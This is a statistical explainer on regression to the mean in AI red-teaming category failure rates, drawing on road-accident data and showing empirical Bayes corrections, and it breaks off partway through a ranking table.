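# Regression to the mean when AI red-teaming targets the worst-performing categories

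## Why the worst categories improve when nothing is fixed

Red-teaming is the practice of testing an AI model by trying to make it fail or behave harmfully. The red team, which may consist of people, other AI models or both, sends the model inputs that ask for something it should refuse, such as a fabricated news story or instructions for a weapon. A grader, also a person or a program, decides whether each response counts as a failure. To find where the model is weak, teams usually sort the inputs into categories, which can be types of harm, tasks or clusters of similar prompts. A category's observed failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts in a given set of results. Where the inputs are attacks, researchers call this figure the attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and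 found this measure in 66 of them.

Given such a list of rates, most teams send their next round of testing, or their engineers, to the categories at the top. Some of those categories are there because the model is weak in them, and others are there partly because the first test happened to go badly. That bad luck will not, on average, recur, so if the team tests the top categories again, their scores will tend to improve even if nobody has changed the model. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme measurement tend to be less extreme when measured again.

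Road engineers have faced this problem for decades because they also pick the worst sites to treat. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Application of an Improved Accident Analysis Method for Highway Safety Evaluations* (1994) explains that a site with an unusually high accident count will probably have fewer accidents in the next period "even without any intervention at that site". An engineer who only compares the counts before and after a treatment will therefore tend to overestimate its effect.

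To reason about luck, one must distinguish a category's observed failure rate from its true failure rate, which is the rate a team would see with unlimited attempts of the same kind on the same model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) likewise treat the attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and they stress that this probability depends heavily on what kind of attempt is counted. For example, a prompt that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so a team that counts the best of many tries is estimating something different from a team that counts single tries. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports simulations in which changing the attackers' instructions changed both the attacks and the harms they revealed. Changes like these move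 the true rate itself, whereas regression to the mean moves the observed rate while the true rate stays the same.

### Where chance enters a failure rate

The first source of chance is which prompts the team happens to try. A category such as "fraud" covers endless possible requests, and the team tries a few dozen. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put the usual size of a public set of harmful prompts at 100 to 500 and note studies that used only 40 or 50. They calculate that if 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. A single category has fewer prompts than the whole test set, so its rate is usually less certain. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a set of 160 prompts divided among 16 categories, or ten per category.

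The model's own output is random too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four small open models, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one verdict. At temperature zero, where a model should in principle give the same answer every time, 5% to 12% still did, partly because of the grader. Instability varied widely by category. Larsen called a prompt unstable when fewer than 16 of its 20 verdicts agreed. By that measure, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts, though the prompts were sorted by keyword and the self-harm group is very small.

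*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of a single result into the variance between questions (luck in which prompts are drawn) and the average variance between repeated answers to the same question (randomness in the output). When each result is either failure or no failure, the two always add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true failure rate. Suppose that in one category a fifth of all possible prompts fail every time and the rest never do, while in another every prompt fails one time in five. With 50 fresh prompts, each run once, the two categories' scores are equally noisy. But rerunning the *same* 50 prompts reproduces the first category's score exactly, while the second category's score can change. A score that holds steady on a rerun may therefore still reflect a good deal of luck in the choice of prompts.

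Human attackers also perform better on some days than others, and the results of attack programs vary between runs. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that the same attack can have a different success rate when it starts from a different random seed.

The last source of random error is the grader. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, gives an example, although it concerns usefulness rather than safety. The same automated grader scored the same 100 replies four times and passed 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them, so all of the variation came from the grader. A category that ranks among the worst partly because of such error will tend to score better when it is graded again, even if nothing has been fixed.

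A grader can also err in the same direction every time, and that error does not shrink when the test is repeated. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected observed failure rate as the true failure rate times the share of real failures the grader catches, plus the proportion of harmless responses times the share of them it wrongly flags. Suppose the model fails on 20% of prompts in each of two categories, and the grader catches 90% of those failures. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses in one category and 20% in the other, the observed rates will be about 22% and 34%, however often the team repeats the test.

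Graders do show this kind of category-dependent bias. Wan and colleagues ran eight graders on the same model outputs and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader missed 16 of the 26 successes that a human had marked for one model, and 14 of those 16 were replies to requests for misinformation. Another flagged 34 replies that the human had not counted, of which 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and weapons. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated graders with 6,642 human labels and also finds that accuracy varies with the type of harm. Its main result, that accuracy is close to chance, comes from responses that an additional grader had already flagged, so it describes hard cases rather than typical ones. In the arithmetic below, "true rate" means the long-run rate that the team's own grader would record, including any bias.

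### The regression identity

Write a category's observed rate as its true rate plus an error, and suppose that the error averages zero whatever the true rate is. Errors and true rates are then uncorrelated, so the variance of the observed rates across categories is the variance of the true rates plus the variance of the errors. The best straight-line prediction of the true rate from the observed rate passes through the average of both. Its slope is the covariance of true and observed rates divided by the variance of the observed rates. Since the error adds nothing to that covariance, the slope comes to

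variance of true rates ÷ (variance of true rates + variance of errors).

This fraction is the reliability: the share of the variance in observed rates that comes from true differences between categories. It runs from 0 to 1, and it gives the identity on which everything else rests:

**expected true rate = average + reliability × (observed rate − average)**

If the reliability is 1, the observed rates need no correction. If it is 0, the ranking is pure noise, and the best estimate for every category is the average. In between, the best estimate keeps only part of a category's observed distance from the average. A team should expect the rest to disappear on a retest with fresh prompts, which are drawn by the same rule as the first ones but were not used to pick the category or train a fix. The formula applies unchanged to a category picked *because* it had the highest observed rate, since the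 pick depended only on the observed rates and the formula already takes the category's observed rate into account.

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a study of how errors travel through hiring panels, peer review and model leaderboards, derives the identity for true values and errors that both follow a normal distribution, where it is exact. It is also exact for counts of failures in independent attempts if the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In other cases it is still the best straight-line estimate, but the real relationship may be curved. The identity works well when categories differ by degrees, but badly when one is fundamentally different from the rest. For example, if nineteen categories have a true rate of 10%, one has a true rate of 60%, and each is tested with 50 prompts, an observed rate of 58% almost certainly belongs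 to the 60% category, yet the formula would pull it down to about 52%.

### Twenty categories, fifty prompts each

Suppose a red team tests 20 categories with 50 prompts each and runs every prompt once. The true failure rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so most categories have a true rate between 15% and 25%. These figures are invented, but the number of prompts and the spread are plausible.

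The variance of the true rates is 0.05², or 0.0025. The variance of a single result, *p*(1 − *p*), averages 0.1575 across the categories, and dividing by 50 gives an error variance of 0.00315. The two variances add up to 0.00565. The reliability is 0.0025 ÷ 0.00565, or about 0.44, which means that more than half of the variance in the team's table of results is due to chance.

The observed rates in that table have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, the square root of 0.00565. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.867 standard deviations above the mean, a figure Arbuzov uses for a leaderboard of 20 models. That puts the worst category about 14 points above the average, at 34%, or 17 failures in 50. By the identity, its expected true rate is 20 + 0.44 × 14, or about 26%, so about eight of the 14 points are luck.

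If the team leaves the model alone and retests this category with 50 fresh prompts, it should expect about 13 failures instead of 17. The second count will be lower than the first roughly four times in five. An engineer who had changed something between the tests would probably take credit for the drop of nearly a quarter. Categories with few failures tend to move in the opposite direction. A category with 3 failures in 50 has an expected true rate of about 14%, more than double the observed 6%, and will probably look worse on the next test even if the model hasn't changed.

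Reliability depends heavily on the number of prompts per category. With the same spread of true failure rates, it drops to about 0.14 at ten prompts per category, as in the 160-prompt set above, and a category that fails four times out of ten has an expected true failure rate of only 23%. With 200 prompts per category, reliability rises to about 0.76.

Even 0.44 is somewhat too high, because the calculation treats the 50 attempts in a category as independent, and often they are not. One attacker may write all the fraud prompts, or one template that happens to work may be used throughout the category, and then the errors are correlated. Arbuzov gives the standard formula for the variance of an average of correlated terms. Under that formula, a correlation of just 0.02 between attempts nearly doubles the error variance and cuts reliability to about 0.29, and adding more prompts from the same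 template does little to raise it.

### Accidents in Ontario and Israel

Road accident records provide a large, public example of this effect, with data for the following period. In 1983 two road-safety researchers gathered accident records from several countries to persuade colleagues who doubted that the effect was large enough to matter. Their largest set of road sections covered Ontario's King's Highways, excluding freeways, divided into 20,762 one-kilometre sections. They grouped the sections by the number of accidents away from intersections in one year and found each group's average for the next year. The last column of the table applies the regression identity to the first-year counts, using the counts' average of 0.71 and a reliability of about 0.58 calculated from their spread.

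| Accidents in first year | Number of sections | Average in second year | Prediction from the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,859 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 4,457 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1,884 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 791 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 374 | 2.36 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 160 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| 6 | 95 | 3.70 | 3.78 |
| 7 | 62 | 4.97 | 4.36 |
| 8 | 33 | 4.82 | 4.94 |
| 9 | 14 | 6.93 | 5.52 |
| 10 or more (average 13.3) | 33 | 10.39 | 8.03 |

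Sections with seven accidents in the first year averaged 4.97 in the second. Across all sections with seven or more, accidents fell from 1,264 to 907. The researchers noted that if the ministry had hired a shaman to pray over those sections, the prayers would have seemed to cut accidents by about 30%. Sections with no accidents in the first year averaged 0.40 in the second. A straight line fits the middle of the table well but predicts too few accidents at the top, where a handful of sections really were much more dangerous than the rest. This pattern is expected when true rates have a long upper tail.

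The researchers granted that the ministry might have treated some sections by the second year, and that weather or policing might have changed. But the average across the whole network rose from 0.707 accidents per section to 0.746, so a general improvement can't explain the fall in accidents on the worst sections. To address the possibility of treatment, they also had Swedish data on 2,637 rural junctions that nobody had physically altered. Junctions with two or more reported accidents in the first period still improved by 28% to 43% in the second, after adjustment for traffic and period length.

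The same researchers tested whether collecting more data before choosing would help, using seven years of records from 828 kilometres of rural road in Israel. They treated the last year as the "after" period and chose sections based on one or more of the years before it. The entries below are the changes in yearly accidents without any treatment.

| Yearly accidents needed for selection | 1 year of history | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
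|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | −40% | −30% | −21% | −14% |
| 2 or more | −49% | −43% | −30% | −24% |
| 3 or more | −55% | −41% | −33% | −21% |

A longer history shrinks the effect, because more data means higher reliability, but does not remove it. Even after six years, the sections with three or more accidents a year improved by a fifth on their own, although only seven sections still qualified and the individual percentages in that row are uncertain. A stricter threshold makes the fall larger. With one year of data, accidents fell by 55% on sections with three or more, against 40% on sections with one or more. For a red team, adding prompts is like adding years of data, and looking only at the worst two or three categories is like using the stricter threshold.

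### Other reasons for a falling score

Regression to the mean is one of several things that can lower a bad category's score between two tests, and each leaves different evidence.

If a new model version refuses more, or the team switches to a more lenient grader, failure rates will tend to fall in good and bad categories alike, lowering the overall average. Regression to the mean leaves that average roughly unchanged, because rises in the best categories offset falls in the worst. It also happens only once. In the example above, the worst category falls from 34% to about 26% on the second test and should stay near 26% on a third test with fresh prompts, because nobody selected it for its second result.

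A real improvement lowers the true rate, so the measured rate falls by more than chance alone would produce. If an engineer works on the 34% category and it comes back at 20%, it is fairer to compare the new rate with the 26% expected without a repair than with the original 34%. The repair then accounts for about 6 of the 14 percentage points. The overstatement can be similarly large in road safety. For injury accidents at 13 Minnesota junctions with new traffic signals, the Federal Highway Administration estimated a 38% reduction without correcting for regression to the mean and a 23% reduction with the correction.

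A separate problem arises if the developers train the model on the failed prompts, because it may learn to refuse those prompts and little else. The failure rate on the old prompts then drops sharply while the category's true failure rate hardly moves. A retest with fresh prompts exposes this memorisation, but it does not expose regression to the mean. Regression appears in full on fresh prompts, because both the prompts and the model's outputs are sampled again. If a team retests with fresh prompts and its worst category still improves, it has ruled out memorisation, but the improvement may still be regression.

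Few studies have measured this effect directly in AI models, and none appears to have followed the categories of a complete red-teaming programme through selection and retest, so the size of the effect in red-teaming has to be calculated. The closest evidence comes from ordinary benchmark questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each to two successive versions of a small Llama model. Among the analysed questions that the older version answered correctly at most a fifth of the time, the newer version did better on 163 by more than measurement error could explain, and worse on none. Among those the older version answered correctly at least four-fifths of the time, the newer version did worse on 105 and better on none.

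Cacioli interprets this as regression toward the middle, mixed with random noise and real effects of training, and notes that regression cannot explain why the newer Llama got worse at physics while a newer Qwen model got worse at law, because it does not depend on subject matter. The case for regression is weaker than the lopsided counts suggest. The analysis left out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, so a question that the older model never answered correctly could stay in only if the newer one did better on it. Reliability was also about 0.97 with ten runs per question, so a question with an observed accuracy of 10%, against an average of 37%, has an expected true accuracy of about 11%. Luck therefore explains very little of the low score, and most of the movement must have been real change in how the two versions handled particular questions. A red team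 that compares its worst categories across two model versions will also see real changes of this kind, on top of the regression that comes from testing each category with only a few dozen prompts.

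## Correcting category failure rates with empirical Bayes

To use the regression identity, a red team needs the average true failure rate and the reliability. The average is easier to estimate because luck largely cancels out across 20 categories, whereas reliability depends on the spread of the true rates, which the team cannot see. Empirical Bayes methods estimate this spread from the same table of results and use it to correct each category's rate. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it moves every observed rate towards the average of a reference group of comparable categories. The less data a category has, the further its rate moves. The example below uses all the categories in the test as the reference group, but a different group can give a different answer.

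### From a table of results to corrected rates

Suppose the 20 categories in the earlier example, with 50 prompts each, had these failure counts: 17, 15, 14, 14, 13, 13, 12, 12, 11, 11, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 3. The average is 10 failures in 50, or 20%. The team can correct the rates in four steps.

1. Estimate the noise variance in each category. For an observed rate *r* from *n* independent attempts, it is *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ (*n* − 1). The category with 17 failures gets 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 49, or 0.0046, and the one with 3 failures gets 0.0012. The average over all 20 is 0.00316.
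2. Subtract that average from the variance of the 20 observed rates, which is 0.00564. This leaves about 0.0025 for true differences between categories, a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.
3. Fit a beta distribution with the same mean and variance. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, add up to 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.0025 − 1, or 63. Since the mean is 20%, *a* is a fifth of 63, or 12.6, and *b* is 50.4.
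4. Compute each corrected rate as (*a* + failures) ÷ (*a* + *b* + attempts). For 17 failures in 50, this is 29.6 ÷ 113, or 26.2%.

The result matches the regression identity, because 50 ÷ 113 is the reliability of 0.44. The fitted distribution, Beta(12.6, 50.4), is the prior, which describes the true failure rates we would expect in a category before seeing its results. Using it has the same effect as adding 63 prompts to the category, 12.6 of them failures. A category with 68 failures in 200 prompts has the same observed rate of 34%, but its corrected rate is 30.6% because its own data outweigh the 63 added prompts. A category with 4 failures in 10 prompts drops from 40% to 22.7%, so the correction can change the order of categories that differ in size.

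Adding a category's results to the prior also gives a range for its true failure rate. For the worst category, the updated distribution is Beta(29.6, 83.4), with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points.

| Failures in 50 | Observed rate | Corrected rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 34% | 26.2% | 19% to 35% |
| 14 | 28% | 23.5% | 16% to 32% |
| 11 | 22% | 20.9% | 14% to 29% |
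| 7 | 14% | 17.3% | 11% to 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 13.8% | 8% to 21% |

A standard interval for 17 failures in 50, computed from that category alone, runs from 22% to 48%. The corrected range is lower and about a third narrower because it also uses data from the other 19 categories. But it is somewhat too narrow, because the calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the estimated prior.

To check the reliability without assuming a distribution, a team can split each category's prompts at random into two halves and calculate the correlation, *c*, between the two sets of rates. The reliability of the full test is then 2*c* ÷ (1 + *c*). In this example the halves should correlate at about 0.28, which again gives a reliability of 0.44.

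### The versions for road accidents

Accidents have no fixed number of attempts, so road researchers use different distributions. They assume that the yearly count at each site follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, and that the true rates across sites follow a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers. *Empirical Bayes Methods in Road Safety Research* (Vogelesang, 1997), a survey for the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, gives a simple way to fit this model. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the average noise variance is the average count, and the reliability is 1 − (mean ÷ variance), using the mean and variance of the counts across sites. The reliability of 0.58 for the Ontario counts comes from their mean of 0.71 and variance of about 1.7.

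The corrected rate has almost the same form as before. Carriquiry and Pawlovich (2004), in *From Empirical Bayes to Full Bayes*, write it as (α + accidents) ÷ (β + exposure), where α and β are the parameters of the gamma prior. Exposure can be years of data or traffic volume. In Ontario the prior is equivalent to about 0.72 years of data with 0.51 accidents, so a section with seven accidents in one year has a corrected rate of 7.51 ÷ 1.72, or about 4.4 a year.

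Shrinking every site towards one average makes little sense if some carry far more traffic than others. Engineers therefore fit an accident prediction model, which gives each site its own expected value. In an example with simulated junctions, Carriquiry and Pawlovich estimate that crashes rise with traffic to the power of 0.497, so four times the traffic brings about twice the crashes. The corrected count is then

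***w* × predicted count + (1 − *w*) × observed count, where *w* = 1 ÷ (1 + *k* × predicted count).**

Here *k* measures how much sites still differ when the model predicts the same count for them. If they differ a lot, *k* is large and each site's own record gets most of the weight. A red team could similarly predict a category's failure rate from its language, type of harm and kind of attack.

The two researchers who gathered the Ontario records preferred a rule that doesn't assume a gamma distribution. They estimated next year's total accidents on the sections that had *k* accidents this year by counting this year's accidents on the sections that had *k* + 1. The rule follows from the Poisson formula. If a section's true rate is *m*, then *m* times its chance of having *k* accidents equals (*k* + 1) times its chance of having *k* + 1 accidents. Summing this over all sections gives the rule,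 however the true rates are distributed.

In Ontario, 62 sections had seven accidents in the first year and 33 had eight. The rule predicts (8 × 33) ÷ 62, or 4.3, second-year accidents for each section that had seven, and the actual average was 4.97. Accidents rose across the network, which explains part of the gap. Chance could explain the rest, since the estimate depends on only 33 sections and has a standard error of about 0.7. For the 47 sections with nine or more accidents in the first year, the rule predicts a total of 440 in the second, exactly the number the police recorded. The straight-line identity predicts only about 342.

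This flexibility makes the estimates noisy. For sections with eight accidents the rule predicts 3.8, less than for sections with seven, because few sections happened to have nine. Vogelesang describes the trade-off using results by the statistician Herbert Robbins, who had derived the rule earlier. The gamma method is more precise if the true rates follow a gamma distribution, but otherwise it can settle on a wrong answer no matter how much data is collected. The *k* + 1 rule approaches the right answer in either case, but needs many sites to do so.

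The rule is usually a poor choice for a red team. With a fixed number of prompts, failures follow a binomial distribution, and the same derivation gives an estimate of the average *odds* of failure, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), instead of the average rate, *p*. The two are nearly equal at a failure rate of 2%, but at 34% the odds are 0.52. A red team also has too few categories. In the example above, the rule would give an estimate of zero for the worst category, because no category had 18 failures, and for the category with 15 failures, because none had 16. The rule might work for a company that sorts millions of conversations into thousands of topics and counts rare failures in each, provided the topics have similar numbers of conversations.

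### A test on language models

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, ran an early test of empirical Bayes on language models. They wanted to estimate a model's accuracy on a narrow topic from a handful of questions, which is the same statistical problem as estimating a category's failure rate. They compared the plain average for each topic, a regression that predicts the topic's accuracy from other information, and an empirical Bayes estimate that combines the two:

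**estimate = *B* × regression prediction + (1 − *B*) × plain average, where *B* = noise variance ÷ (noise variance + *A*).**

*A* is the variance of the true accuracies around the regression's predictions. To estimate it, the researchers square the difference between each observed accuracy and its prediction, subtract the noise variance, and average over topics. If the result is negative, they set *A* to zero. They fit the regression on one half of the topics and calculate *A* on the other half, then swap the halves, so that the regression doesn't seem more accurate than it is because it was fitted to noise in the same data used to calculate *A*.

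The usual estimate of the noise variance, *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*, is zero for a category with no failures, so the formula leaves that category's rate uncorrected even if it had only ten prompts. The beta method avoids this. With the prior above, 0 failures in 10 becomes 12.6 ÷ 73, or 17%.

To check the estimates, the researchers treated a model's accuracy on all the questions in a large set as the truth. They then drew small samples, with at least ten questions for each topic of reasonable size, made all three estimates, and repeated this 1,000 times. They used four small open models and 12 multiple-choice data sets, which had between 40 and more than 200 groups.

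Fogliato and colleagues report that the mean squared error (the average squared gap between estimate and truth) was on average 20% lower for empirical Bayes than for regression, and 30% lower than for the plain average. Because this measure squares the errors, a 30% reduction means the typical error is about 16% smaller. When every topic had the same number of questions, the median results across data sets were as follows, with the plain average's error set to 1.

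| Questions per topic | Regression | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

Regression helped when data were scarce and hurt when they were plentiful, while empirical Bayes beat the plain average at every sample size. In theory, if the prior is exactly right, the mean squared error after shrinkage equals the plain average's error times the reliability. Shrinkage should therefore cut the error in the 20-category example by about 56%, much more than it did on the benchmark. The benchmark's smaller gains suggest that its topics differed more from one another than the example's categories do, that the estimates of the spread were imperfect, or both.

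The plain average was the most accurate method in one comparison, on the tasks requiring written answers in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Its mean squared error was 0.0010, against 0.0016 for empirical Bayes and 0.0195 for regression, or typical errors of about 3, 4 and 14 percentage points. Most groups in BIG-bench are large, so the plain averages were already precise, and giving even a little weight to the regression's poor predictions made the empirical Bayes estimates worse.

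The regression used the text of the questions, the model's confidence and the model's identity, but removing the topic information made little difference. Its predictions differed between models but hardly at all between topics for the same model. Most of the benefit therefore came from something close to shrinking each topic's estimate towards that model's own average, which any red team can do without machine learning.

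The test used ordinary questions, not attacks. Its 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than the usual ones and still contained the true value more than 90% of the time in most data sets. But that coverage is guaranteed only on average over all groups, not for each group, so the intervals could miss the true value more often for the extreme categories, which matters when a team looks only at its worst ones. The researchers advise against minimising the average error over all groups if one cares only about some of them.

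### Few categories, and full Bayesian models

The accuracy of a correction depends on the estimate of the spread, which improves with the number of categories. With 20 categories the estimate is imprecise. If the rates are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the reliability in the example runs from about 0.03 to 0.74, so the corrected rate of the worst category could be anywhere from 20% to 30%.

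With fewer categories, the method can give every category the same corrected rate. This happens when the observed variance is smaller than the noise variance, because the estimated spread is then zero. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and the team tests eight categories with 50 prompts each, it will happen about one time in five. Fogliato and colleagues saw signs of this weakness in additional tests on tabular data. Two of the eight prediction tasks had fewer than ten groups, and in those tasks regression alone did better than empirical Bayes, although both still beat the plain average.

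Empirical Bayes estimates the average and the spread and then treats them as known. A full Bayesian model accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates by giving the average and the spread their own prior distributions and averaging the corrected rates over all the values that are plausible given the data. For the worst category in the example, a rough calculation shows that this raises the standard deviation of the true rate from 4.1 to about 4.9 points. With 200 categories it would be about 4.2, so the two approaches would nearly agree.

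Carriquiry and Pawlovich favour the full Bayesian version for road data. They argue that engineers who treat a fitted prediction model as exact will usually overstate their precision. Their simulated example has 20 junctions with two years of crashes. Among the ten without traffic signals, the raw rates range from 0.41 to 1.66 crashes per 1,000 vehicles entering each day, but the full Bayesian estimates range only from 0.92 to 1.12. The model also gives a range for each junction, such as 0.76 to 1.35 for the first.

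*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a full Bayesian framework and free software for AI evaluations, both from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The framework can represent several layers at once, with repeated answers grouped within questions, questions within subjects, and subjects within broader domains. It assumes that the categories' log-odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), vary around a common average, so each estimate shrinks towards the layer above it. The software draws thousands of plausible sets of values, and the analyst has to check that separate runs agree before trusting the result.

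One of their examples shows why the choice of average matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The statistical model's overall estimate instead lies midway between the two domains' rates. A red team that has tested one category far more than the others should likewise avoid shrinking their rates towards a pooled rate that mostly reflects that category.

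Luettgau and colleagues illustrate the framework on real evaluations but, unlike Fogliato and colleagues, do not test it against known rates. Their claim that it gives robust estimates from fewer than 20 data points therefore rests mainly on statistical theory and experience in other fields. With so little data, the prior for the spread also affects the estimates. In their coding and reasoning example, this prior puts nearly all its weight on standard deviations below 0.2 in log-odds. At a failure rate of 20%, 0.2 is about 3 percentage points, while the spread in the red-team example is 5 points, or about 0.31 in log-odds. Their thousands of questions per domain easily outweighed the prior, but a red team that used the same prior for a few small categories could shrink the estimated rates too far toward the mean. Trying several priors would show how much the estimates depend on the choice.

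### Near-duplicate prompts

Similar prompts cause a more serious error. The noise formula assumes independent attempts, so it underestimates the noise when many prompts share a template. Step 2 then subtracts too little, and the method counts the remaining noise as true differences between categories.

A team that ignores correlation will make a smaller correction as the correlation grows, although it should make a larger one. With the correlation of 0.02 considered earlier, the true reliability in the 20-category example is 0.29, but the team would estimate it at about 0.65. It would then correct an observed rate of 34% to 29% instead of 24%.

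Repeated runs of one prompt are an extreme case. Luettgau and colleagues examined 11,650 attempts by four AI models at 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for AI agents. On most tasks the models either passed every time or failed every time, so ten attempts at one task provided far less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, predicted the data better than one that did not.

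A simpler way to allow for templates is to calculate a failure rate for each one. If a category has 50 prompts from ten templates, the noise variance is the variance of the ten template rates divided by ten. In the split-half check, all prompts from one template should go into the same half, because otherwise the template's effect appears in both halves and raises the correlation. If the whole category comes from a single template, neither method can separate that template's effect from the category's true rate, and the team needs more varied prompts.

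### Extreme categories and sparse data

An extreme category is shrunk too far itself and also distorts the correction of the ordinary ones. In the earlier case of nineteen categories with a true rate of 10% and one with 60%, the outlier raises the estimated spread enough to bring the reliability to about 0.86. An ordinary category that fails 18% of the time by bad luck then gets a corrected rate of 17%, although its true rate is 10%. Without the outlier, the estimated spread would be almost zero, and the correction would move that category close to 10%.

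The team can check whether this has happened by running the correction with and without the suspected outlier. If the other categories' rates change a lot, the team can estimate the extreme category's rate from its own data alone and correct the rest separately, or fit a mixture of two distributions, one for ordinary categories and one for extreme ones. But removing a category just because it had the highest failure rate would leave any luck in that rate uncorrected. Here, 29 failures in 50 are far beyond what chance could produce in a category with a true rate of 10%, but 17 in 50 among the original 20 categories are not.

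The danger is greater when an extreme category has hardly any data. Suppose a new category has a true failure rate of 60% and the model fails on three of five prompts. With the prior from the 20-category example, the corrected rate is only 23%, because the prior gets about 93% of the weight. The team would learn far more from running five more prompts, which takes little effort, than from using a better formula.

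A prediction model can replace the common average with a value more specific to the category, but the model may be wrong where data are thin. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how choosing the option with the best predicted result tends to favor options whose results the model overestimates. In one example, a treatment's true benefit rises steadily with the dose, then falls sharply to zero near the maximum. A straight line fits nearly all the data well, but it predicts the greatest benefit at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is zero.

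They also simulated assigning refugees to 43 locations, designing the simulation so that no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. Prediction models that passed the usual accuracy checks still predicted gains of around 60% from the assignments they recommended. Splitting the data and fitting a second model for the evaluation does not solve the problem, because models of the same type tend to make the same mistakes where data are sparse.

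Bastani and colleagues study decisions about people and treatments, but the same mechanism could affect a red team's corrected failure rates. Suppose a regression overestimates failure rates for a language in which the team has tried few prompts. Categories in that language will have high corrected rates, because the correction gives little weight to their own sparse data, and the team will pick them as the worst. Refitting the regression on another half of the old results would probably repeat the mistake. Testing fresh prompts in those categories would reveal it, because the failure rates on those prompts do not depend on the regression.

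### When more data makes the correction unnecessary

Some road engineers have argued that a few years of records make these methods unnecessary. In *The Magnitude of the Regression to the Mean Effect in Traffic Crashes*, De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues cite a study which concluded that regression to the mean becomes insignificant with three or more years of data. They tested this claim on dangerous junctions in Flanders. The government selected the junctions using crashes from 1997 to 1999 but did not start rebuilding them until 2003, so the crash records from 2000 to 2002 show what happened without treatment.

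Injury crashes fell by 13% at 169 junctions that had many of them. After allowing for the general trend across Flanders, De Pauw and colleagues attribute a fall of almost 9% to regression to the mean. If the trend is calculated only from junctions on regional roads, the estimate is 5%, which is not quite statistically significant. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, at 143 junctions selected for having at least three of them, the regression effect was 37%. Both results come from three years of data, but severe crashes are rarer, so chance affects their three-year counts much more. The number of years therefore isn't enough to determine whether a correction is necessary.

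Other road data also show the effect shrinking gradually as more years of data are included, though at different speeds. In accident records from the English county of Hertfordshire, Vogelesang reports a regression effect of more than 20% with one year of data, about 11% with two and about 8% with three. In the Israeli records, the effect was still larger than about 8% after six years.

A red team can use the size of the prior to calculate how many prompts it needs in each category for a given reliability. If the prior contains *a* + *b* imaginary prompts, the reliability with *n* real prompts is *n* ÷ (*n* + *a* + *b*), which reaches 0.9 when *n* is 9(*a* + *b*). The table applies this formula to three invented cases.

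| Average true failure rate | Standard deviation of true rates | Size of the prior (*a* + *b*) | Reliability with 50 prompts | Prompts per category for a reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 points | 6 | 0.89 | 55 |
| 20% | 5 points | 63 | 0.44 | 567 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 783 | 0.06 | about 7,000 |

If categories differ as widely as in the first row, 50 independent prompts per category are nearly enough, and the correction barely changes the results. The last row has the same spread relative to its average as the second, but failures are ten times rarer, as with severe crashes. With 50 prompts per category, the observed differences between its categories would be almost entirely due to chance. A well-defended model could easily have failure rates like these, and a team testing it would need either thousands of prompts per category or a correction so strong that most categories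 get nearly the same rate.

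## Ranking categories and deciding which to flag

In the 20-category example, correcting the rates keeps the categories in the same order, because each has 50 prompts and is corrected toward the same average. But it narrows the gap between the worst and best categories from 28 percentage points to about 12, which matters when a team has to decide whether the worst category is bad enough to act on.

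However, the correction can change the order of categories of different sizes. Suppose the team adds three such categories and corrects them with the same prior, Beta(12.6, 50.4). Phishing fails 8 times in 20 and defamation 60 times in 200, so phishing has the higher observed rate, 40% against 30%. But phishing's corrected rate is 20.6 ÷ 83, or 24.8%, and defamation's is 72.6 ÷ 263, or 27.6%, so defamation now ranks higher. The chance that defamation has the higher true rate is about 70%.

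| Category | Failures | Observed rate | Corrected rate | Chance that the true rate is above 25% | Chance that it is above 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | 60 of 200 | 30% | 27.6% | 83% | 0.5% |
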